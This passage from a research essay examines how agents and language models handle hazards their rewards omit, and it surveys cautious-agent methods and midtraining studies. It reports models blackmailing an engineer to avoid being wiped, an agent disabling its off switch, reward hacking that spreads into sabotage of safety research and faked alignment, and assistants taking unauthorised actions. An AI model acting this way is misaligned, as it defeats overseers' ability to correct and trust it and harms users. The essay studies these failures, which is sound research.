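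As in Alice's small grid, avoiding every unfamiliar cell is worthwhile only if more than 40% of them are lava. If the true lava weight were −1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.4%. Blanket caution makes sense against rare catastrophes but is a poor policy for ordinary nuisances, and a robot that does not recognise a cell may not know which it faces.

The drawbacks of caution also depend on how well the agent picks the cases that need it. Löhr and colleagues simulated a hospital that sends each patient home, treats them for flu or admits them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis counts as a loss of 20, while admitting a healthy patient counts as a loss of 8. One group of sepsis patients had unusual symptoms, and the training data included only about 6 of the 120 cases.

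An ordinary network's decisions had a mean cost of 1.63 per patient, and the worst tenth had a mean cost of 10.2. The credal method reduced the mean for the worst tenth to 6.7 and raised the overall mean only to 1.97. Applying the same risk-averse rule to point estimates, or to ranges from an ensemble, also reduced the worst costs, but it roughly tripled the overall mean because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care, which a hospital could do without machine learning.

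### Where the planner puts zero

Worst-case planning also has a mathematical difficulty. Adding the same features to every option can reverse a worst-case planner's choice, whereas it would not affect the choice of a planner that maximises the average score.

The appendix to "Inverse Reward Design" describes a planner that chooses between two actions by comparing their worst-case rewards. If the second action's features are subtracted from both, the second action scores zero under every hypothesis about the reward weights. The first action's worst case is then below zero unless it is at least as good as the second under every hypothesis, so the planner nearly always picks the second. Subtracting the first action's features instead would make it pick the first.

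In Alice's grid, with lava weights of +10, 0 and −10, whether the robot enters the lava depends on whether the scores are measured in the usual way or relative to the short route.

| Lava weight | Short route, usual score | Detour, usual score | Short route, relative score | Detour, relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 16 | 2 | 0 | −14 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| −10 | −4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Worst case | −4 | 2 | 0 | −14 |

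With the usual scores, the robot goes around the lava, as before. With relative scores, it compares 0 for the lava route with a worst case of −14 for the detour, so it drives through the lava. The detour's worst case is that lava turns out to be highly rewarding and the robot misses it. Under every weight, the difference between the two routes' scores is the same in both versions. A robot is cautious only relative to some default, and whoever chooses the features may set that default without noticing.

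Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. One gives the starting state a score of zero, which makes a very uncertain robot try to stay where it is. Another gives zero to the average features of the robot's training routes, so that an uncertain robot tries to reproduce what it would have met in training. The third subtracts a different number for each set of weights wᵢ:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ.

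This number measures how much reward the available routes offer under wᵢ, so a route scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every hypothesis.

The training average worked best in their preliminary comparison. They suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like those in its training. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. On a map where every route crossed something new, the training average would give Alice's robot little guidance.

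### A default price on change

A designer can also make the agent pay for changes that the reward does not mention, without trying to infer what anyone thinks of them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a version called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and the agent pays whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

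penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing, R is the designer's reward, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

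Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each with a value of 10 if the agent does nothing. Taking a step changes these values to 10, 11 and 9, so the penalty is 2 and the scaled penalty is 2/30, or about 0.07. Breaking a machine changes them to 10, 3 and 2, so the scaled penalty is 15/30, or 0.5. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the agent loses about 0.04 of reward for the step and about 0.34 for the breakage, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

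Random goals help because some damage makes almost any goal harder to achieve, including the one the designer should have written. In small gridworlds, five random goals were enough. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then used a single random goal in larger environments. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with what they call modest overhead.

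Lava that damages a robot's wheels makes many goals harder to reach, so the formula would penalize Alice's robot for crossing it even if her reward had no lava term. But the size of the penalty has little to do with how much she minds. Harm that leaves the auxiliary goals equally attainable incurs no penalty, and a helpful change is penalized as much as a harmful one of the same size, because the formula uses the absolute difference.

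The method also failed one of its first tests, in which an agent had two steps to disable its off switch or the run would end. A version that learned without a model of the world disabled the switch. An example with "stay switched on" as the only auxiliary goal, a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of γ shows why. Disabling the switch now makes 1/(1 − γ) attainable. Doing nothing now still leaves γ/(1 − γ) attainable, since the agent could disable the switch on the next step. The difference is exactly 1, whereas a comparison with actually shutting down would have given 250 with γ at 0.996. Turner and colleagues propose making the comparison over several steps of inaction, which requires a model of the world.

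Raising λ does not solve the problem, because once λ exceeds 1 the agent never finishes the task. Reaching the goal ends the run, after which the agent can pursue no auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty for finishing is 1 and the net reward is 1 − λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists among the method's main limitations the lack of a principled way to choose λ and the lack of formal guarantees about how often the agent causes harm.

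Penalties that use doing nothing as their reference point can also fail. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have destroyed it. If the penalty compares the present world with one in which the robot had never acted, the robot may rescue the vase, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

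### Handing control to a mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent that can respond to unfamiliar situations by handing control to a mentor, either a human operator or a trusted program. The rewards the agent receives lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −L, where L is large, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose.

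Consider the hypothesis that the world will continue as before until the agent first enters a red cell, after which every reward will be −L. A history without red cells can never refute it. The agent's prior covers every computable environment and gives less probability to those that take longer to describe, so this hypothesis keeps some small probability q. The agent's *value* is a weighted average of its future rewards and cannot exceed 1. Once the agent has entered a red cell, its predicted value is at most

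(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q.

The mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value is −1 or lower. By this formula, that must happen once q reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% when L is 999. The agent can predict a drop to that level before it moves, so as long as its current value is above −1, its best action will not lead there. Hadfield-Menell suggested on AXRP that a realistic prior would put extra probability on extremely bad outcomes, and this agent has such a prior.

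Mentors also take over at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, so that the agent can learn from what they do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove two results:

- *Capability.* For any small ε, the number of steps among the first T on which the agent does worse than its best mentor by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). The power T^(2/3) is 10,000 when T is a million, although the bound also involves constants.
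- *Safety.* Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises some event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own planning never triggers the event before a mentor has done so.

The safety theorem requires a mentor who stays out of lava, rather than a penalty for lava in the reward. Such a mentor is much easier to provide than the penalty, because Alice would recognise the danger if she were there, even though she never thought of it in advance.

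The theorem requires a larger L for more complex hazards, and each additional bit in an event's description doubles it. The expected number of safety handovers is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment, so this limit doubles too. A small L may be enough to protect against "the floor is red", but protecting against "the robot has broken something its owner treasures" could require an enormous one.

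The proofs also assume an agent that no computer can run, because it considers every computable environment. Ebtekar and Cohen report that versions restricted to events a program can recognise quickly are still very slow. The mentors must avoid the bad event even from situations that the agent created, and the agent may build a successor that lacks the safeguard and that a mentor might be unable to stop. The agent also does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so the safeguard can stop it from achieving outcomes that take more skill than any mentor has.

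### Abstaining without a mentor

A company with a million robots cannot give each one a supervisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has no supervisor and two choices for each input. It can *commit*, following a policy it already has, or *abstain*, in which case it always earns 0 and learns nothing. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on one central, familiar input, and distance from that input measures unfamiliarity.

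Some caution is provably necessary. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, there is a reward function for which every agent that always commits on its first step has an infinite expected loss. Standard algorithms for such problems begin by trying every option once.

Caution has provable limits. Suppose every one of T inputs lies at distance T. In a good world, committing always earns 1, so an agent that never commits gives up T points. In a bad world, committing even once loses mT − 1, where m is the rate at which rewards can fall with distance. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart until it commits, and both losses grow in proportion to T, so no strategy is good in both worlds.

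Between these extremes, their algorithm draws a ball around the familiar input and divides it into small boxes. The agent always abstains outside the ball. Inside, it commits in each box until the average reward there, plus a margin for error, falls below zero, and from then on it abstains in that box. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution with n features, the expected loss compared with ideal choices grows at most like

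T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T).

The last term is the loss from abstaining on every input outside the ball, and it is nearly proportional to T when very unfamiliar inputs are common. The first term grows quickly with the number of features. For a million inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about 1% of T with one feature, 32% with ten and 77% with the 50 numbers per cell used in Lavaland. The guarantee is therefore of little use for an agent with a camera, because images have many features.

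It also relies on assumptions that can fail when the agent meets lava. The agent needs to know m in advance, and a single step from dirt onto lava can change the reward abruptly. Abstaining has to be safe, as it is for a robot on a lawn but not for a car that stops on a motorway. The agent also has to observe the real loss when it commits, but if Alice's reward omits lava, a crossing that ruins the wheels is recorded as a success.

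In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let an agent explore more freely by giving it a conservative policy to fall back on. The agent keeps a running total of safety costs and switches to the fallback when that total plus a pessimistic forecast of further costs reaches a set limit. The forecast adds a penalty for uncertainty about how the world will respond. They prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the limit throughout learning, and they tested the method on real hardware.

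The designer still has to write the safety cost function, which can omit a hazard just as the reward can. The penalty for uncertainty might keep a robot off lava at first, but it would shrink as the robot learned how its wheels moved on it.

### Caution about a language model's answers

The same idea works on language models at a modest scale. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. As N grows, accuracy often rises and then falls, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an odd answer that the reward model overrates.

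Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliar answers. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the language model's ordinary answers. It tends to make larger errors on unusual answers, so they use its error as the penalty:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × (prediction error)².

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The penalty was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy with 512 answers per question.

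| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with caution was higher than the reward model alone achieved with any number of answers. On the other tests, the best approach was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical answer. The penalty for unfamiliarity carried over to new kinds of question better than the reward did.

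The penalty's strength mattered less than it does in attainable utility preservation. On a scale where 0 is the reward model alone and 1 is the penalty alone, final accuracy on GSM8K was 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. The choice of features mattered more. When the second network had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy never exceeded 75% with 512 answers. A more elaborate second network reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because it reproduced the features even of unusual answers well.

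In two examples from the study, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from first to 996th in the reward model's ranking of 1,000 answers, and a short, correct one from 976th to first. Only the correct answer followed the required format, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why the wrong one looked unfamiliar. The method favours typical answers, which helps when a model's typical answers are good. It would penalise a correct solution by an unusual route, and it would do nothing about a harmful answer that the model gives all the time. Yu and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to safety tasks, but they tested it only on reasoning.

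### A fair test of caution

These results are strong evidence that an agent can sometimes detect when it lacks information and avoid harm as a result. Whether the drawbacks of this caution are acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be and on what share of unfamiliar situations in real deployments are harmful, which none of the experiments measured. A company that runs delivery robots could estimate this share by logging every situation the robots' detectors flag as unfamiliar and having people judge afterwards what would have happened if the robot had carried on.

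The agents also need a harder test. One team could build the agent and fix its settings, including λ, L and the reference point. A second team could then choose the surprises, half of them harmful and half harmless or useful, and make both halves look equally strange. The score should include the harm, the task reward and the number of times the agent called for help, since each call takes a person's attention. The test should compare the cautious agent with one that stops equally often but at random. If the cautious agent did no better, its detector would not be helping it choose when to stop.

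Whether caution can replace penalties that nobody thought to write depends mostly on whether the same settings keep both harm and lost reward low in a warehouse, a hospital and a street. If each site needed its own settings, and engineers could find them only by watching accidents there, they would still be learning about hazards one at a time.

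## Whether pretraining supplies the missing penalties in language models

Alice's robot learns about lava only by driving into it, whereas a language model can learn about it from text. *Pretraining* adjusts the model to predict a vast amount of text, which includes accounts of volcanoes, burns and ruined machines. The hope is that the model needs no lava penalty, because it has already learned from the text what the reward leaves out.

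The same text also contains blackmail, sabotage and decades of stories about machines that turn on their makers. A model may fall back on any of this in situations that reward training doesn't cover. The behaviour a model brings from predicting text is its *pretraining prior*. The prior can substitute for a missing penalty only if that behaviour is good in the given situation and later training doesn't change it.

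### Starting values and later pressure

Training on lava-free maps leaves a linear learner's lava weight at its starting value, which pretraining in effect sets. The robot would go around lava if text about lava had set the weight to −8, but would drive into it if the text had somehow left the weight at +3.

Reward training can also overwhelm a good start. Many developers train language models to maximise reward minus a charge for drifting away from the starting model:

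E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, KL measures how far apart they are, and β sets the size of the charge. The policy that maximises this is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

If two actions earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, and the trained model chooses between them with the same odds it started with. But without a lava term, Alice's short route earns 4 points more than the long one, which at β = 1 multiplies the odds of crossing by e⁴, or about 55.

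| Chance of crossing the lava before reward training | Chance afterwards, with no lava penalty |
|---|---|
| 5% | 74% |
| 1% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The formula covers only situations that occur in training, so if the training maps contain no lava, the reward does not directly shape how the model responds to it. The prior is therefore more likely to keep guiding the model's behaviour when a situation is missing from training than when the situation occurs but the reward has no penalty for it.

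### A gap in Claude's safety training

The most detailed account of such a gap comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It had found that models from several companies sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles email learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

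Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible explanations for this behaviour in Claude 4: safety training accidentally rewarded it, it spilled over from training on other tasks, or safety training had a gap. They now think the gap was the main cause. Nearly all the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats. Just as Alice's maps had no lava, these chats had no *agentic* tasks, in which a model acts through tools such as an email program.

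They think Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this account. Reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness also reduced misbehaviour, which counts against the idea that safety training caused it.

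Their other main evidence is that better safety data and better pretraining-style text both helped. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because a remedy can work without reversing what caused the problem.

### Right actions and good reasons

To reduce misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of very similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the responses in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

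They then changed the responses by giving the model extra instructions while it generated them, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new responses, the assistant still did the right thing but also discussed why.

| Training data | Size in tokens (words or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | None | 22% |
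| Near-copies of the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

One likely reason for the difference is that many rules could produce a bare refusal, just as an agent in CoinRun could reach the coin by following a rule of running to the right. Adding an explanation to the refusal leaves fewer possible rules.

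In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests ways to speed up approval, and recommends involving the people responsible for operations. Training on such conversations changed how the model acted when it had an email account and a motive.

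The quality of the advice mattered a lot. As a last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no additional training.

Another drawback of training on near-copies was that it lowered the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment, where the advice data did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, once the robot's training maps include a hazard, its record with that hazard is poor evidence of how it will handle others.

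### Rewriting what the model has read

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the prior by continuing pretraining on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. With a large, well-made set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% starting rate is higher than the 22% above because these models had received little other safety training and the figure covers blackmail alone.

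None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

A simpler change was to add tool descriptions to chats in which users asked for something harmful. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Together with more varied background instructions, this made scores on the agentic tests improve faster during reinforcement learning. The post calls the effect substantial in its introduction but "small but significant" in its results section. The mechanism may resemble moving the coin in CoinRun, since a model that has refused harmful requests both with and without tools is less likely to learn to refuse only when tools are absent.

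These results are good evidence that developers can narrow a gap without training on the case itself, but weaker evidence about hazards nobody has thought of. To produce the advice data, the team gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them and asked for relevant principles. The conversations therefore addressed the same failing as the tests, though in a different form. Alice could not have requested advice about lava, because she had not thought of it. The team also compared many datasets by their scores on these tests, which tends to favour datasets that happen to suit the tests. The stories come closer to a fair test, because they were about good character in general.

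### Rules that appear only in documents

Several groups have studied this kind of training, usually called *midtraining* because it comes between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different documents and then on identical examples of preferences about cheese. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to affordability, and the second's to American values. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. When the researchers trained models on documents about self-preservation and then on single-turn chats, agentic misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another.

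Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to the lava problem in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs under a charter of seven clauses. The documents covered all seven, but the later training examples demonstrated only five. The other two were like a penalty that the model has read about but never received.

| Model | Followed the two missing clauses without charter documents | With charter documents |
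|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

The documents filled part of the gap, but less of it when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses and left only descriptions. In another invented setting, a fictional version of the Python programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as training on the other rules continued.

The effect was also fragile. When every training example was consistent with both the charter and the pursuit of profit, a model with charter documents followed the charter in 90% of later conflicts between the two. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

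OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reported a negative result from three models, one trained on stories of AIs that chose well, one on stories of AIs that chose badly, and one on neither. The models differed as expected on questions that resembled the stories, but after training in reasoning, their average scores on realistic agentic tests did not differ significantly. OpenAI had left out safety training to isolate the effect of the stories, whereas Li and colleagues got their lowest rates by combining documents with examples. Documents may mainly help a model interpret later safety training, in which case they would have little effect without it.

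### Language models in the gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao directly tested whether pretraining supplies the missing penalties by giving language models the grids of Leike and colleagues as text. The prompt showed the board, identified the agent's symbol and listed the four moves. It gave no goal, rewards or safety rules, so a model had to work out from a letter on the board that a cell was lava or water.

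| Task | Hidden score, GPT-5-mini | Hidden score, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Approximate maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal on an island surrounded by water | 46.0 | 45.5 | 45 |
| Get past lava in a shifted layout | −34.1 | −6.5 | 40 |
| Push a box aside without trapping it | 34.8 | 22.8 | 45 |
| Avoid a shortcut that only a supervisor penalises | 13.4 | 12.3 | 40 |

The island test supports the hope that pretraining supplies the missing penalties. All four language models tested this way scored close to the maximum, though nobody had told them to stay out of the water. The two deep reinforcement learning agents of 2017 had needed more than 100 accidents to learn to avoid it. However, stepping into the water ends the run, so a model that pursued only the goal would avoid it too.

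The lava results are only weak evidence against the hope that pretraining supplies the missing penalties. The models correctly identified the lava. In one failed run, GPT-5-mini planned to go around it, miscounted the columns and moved up while still underneath a lava cell. A lava penalty would not have helped a model that was already trying to avoid lava and had lost track of where it was. A successful run scored about 40 and a failed one about −55, so GPT-5-mini's average score implies that it reached the goal roughly one time in five. All four models are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, which may well make fewer such mistakes.

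The box task is closer to Alice's problem, because the visible reward contains no penalty for pushing the box somewhere it can't be moved back from. In the original task, the hidden score deducts up to 10 points for this. All four models had hidden scores 6 to 10 points below their visible ones, so each must have trapped the box in well over half its runs. Text about lava is common, but hardly any text would tell a model that this designer wants the box to remain movable. The pretraining prior is more useful for hazards that nearly everyone recognises than for preferences like Alice's dislike of overnight flights.

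Safe behaviour can also be accidental. In another grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high safety score because it did not resist a switch that shuts it down, but it had misidentified the switch as an item to collect.

### Reinforcement learning on the same boards

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on four of the grids. On the lava task, where the reward includes the correct penalty, scores rose steadily in both training and validation. But they don't report which lava layouts they used for training and which for validation. If validation reused the training layouts, the result shows only that the models learned those layouts, as the 2017 agents did before they failed on new ones.

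In the shortcut task, training penalises the agent for taking the shortcut only in runs where a supervisor is present, while the hidden score deducts the penalty in every run where the agent takes it. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. As Çağatan and Zhao conclude, training widened the gap between the two scores. It also raised the hidden scores, since the untrained models had scored around −50 or worse on both. Training taught the models to reach the goal but not to avoid the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

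On the island, the large models had avoided the water without any penalty for entering it, but reward training without such a penalty taught most of the small models to head for it. Judging by the published scores, the water carried no penalty of its own, since the untrained 14-billion-parameter model averaged −2.1 and must have drowned within about two moves. A model therefore lost about 2 points by drowning at once and 50 by wandering until time ran out. One of the three 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal instead of drowning.

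Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to a lack of exploration. The models found a profitable move immediately and never tried the safer route, so training could not reinforce it. Encouraging exploration delayed the failures but did not prevent them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models whose prior was known exactly because they were trained from scratch. When situations that called for abandoning the prior were rare, reinforcement learning strengthened the prior. Changes to the training recipe, tested over 910 runs, moved the threshold at which this happened but did not remove it. A good prior might persist for the same reason, provided training doesn't reward the model for abandoning it.

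### Rewards that change unrelated behaviour

Training can shift the prior even in situations it never covered. In *emergent misalignment*, for example, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) tries to reproduce a prominent case that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. The Anthropic team gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned full reward. The model learned to cheat, but also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to share its developers' aims, although the reward did not depend on either. Safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats but did not remove its misbehaviour on agentic tasks, the same gap that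 Anthropic found in Claude 4.

Training a deep network in one situation can change its behaviour in others, so if pretraining has associated cheating with other misconduct, rewarding cheating may strengthen the other misconduct too. In Alice's case, rewarding a robot for cutting corners on a lawn could change what it does beside lava.

Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. When Golechha and colleagues tried it with two families of open models, most models learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One small model that had learned about the cheats from documents misbehaved at an average rate of 12.8% across six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time, and its average on the other five was about 2.4%. In a setup that combined documents with hints in the prompt, the largest model misbehaved less after training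 than before.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B, whose general misbehaviour rose as it learned to cheat. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the rise, which supports the idea that the association causes it. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) found almost no effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After learning from examples of cheating, the model gave broadly misaligned answers between 0.8% and 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.45% for the original. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that rewards that seemed harmless were enough to reproduce the effect. These experiments used different models, training methods and tests, so they show that the effect can happen but not how often to expect it.

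Jose and Stastny also tried to break the association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model endorsed this view even under hostile questioning, but after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Other documents, which linked cheating to a particular style of ethical reasoning, did steer the model as intended. Jose and Stastny infer that documents can add an association missing from pretraining more easily than they can override an existing one, though they tested one model in one training environment.

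Broad effects of training can also be useful. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training did not cover.

### Unstated limits in office work

People ask language models to send email and move meetings without listing everything the models should leave alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 such tasks and checked each action against what the user had authorised. The models took unauthorised actions, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. In runs where the model achieved the user's goal, the rate was still 12.8%.

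The models therefore respected unstated limits in most runs, which a robot with only Alice's reward function could have done only by luck. But an assistant that oversteps in roughly one run in seven still needs supervision. The benchmark's tasks contain traps by design, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) examined cases in which an agent should have stopped. Models reliably responded to explicit signals, such as an error message, but missed implicit ones, such as a message about to reach a much wider audience than intended. In several cases a model correctly identified the constraint and then reasoned that it could disregard it. The model had the relevant knowledge from pretraining in those cases but did not act on it.

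### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Real hazards make poor test cases because nobody knows exactly what a model's training data contains about them. Researchers could instead invent hazards, as Baines and colleagues invented a charter, and train some models on documents that describe them as dangerous and others without those documents. Within each group, reward training would leave the hazards out for some models and, for the rest, include them with no penalty and a small reward for crossing them.

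If the documents kept crossings rare in both kinds of reward training, the hope that pretraining supplies the missing penalties would be largely right. If they worked only when the hazard was absent from reward training, pretraining could compensate for incomplete training maps but not for a faulty reward. Varying the gain from crossing would show how large an incentive the prior can outweigh. The harm should not end the task, because a model optimized only for finishing would then avoid the hazard too and look careful.

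The experimenters should also ask each model which cells are dangerous and where its next move will take it. Otherwise they would treat a model that stepped into lava because it miscounted the columns as indifferent to lava.

Predicting the effect on real systems requires knowing how far behaviour spreads beyond the area where it was trained. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave in a certain way in one area, then measured how often they behaved that way there and in other areas. After a standard transformation, the two rates fell close to a straight line, which was the same across model families and sizes. Adjusting only a model's later layers reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour. If caution follows a similar line, developers could estimate how cautious a model will be in an area they left out of training, but they would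 need measurements from comparable areas to fit the line.

A developer could check this on a production model. One team would choose a category of harm and remove all of it from the safety data, including the advice and the stories, without telling the team that designs the training. The developer would test the finished model on that category, then restore the data and train again before release. Comparing the two models would show how much of the safe behaviour came from data about that harm and how much the model would have had without it.
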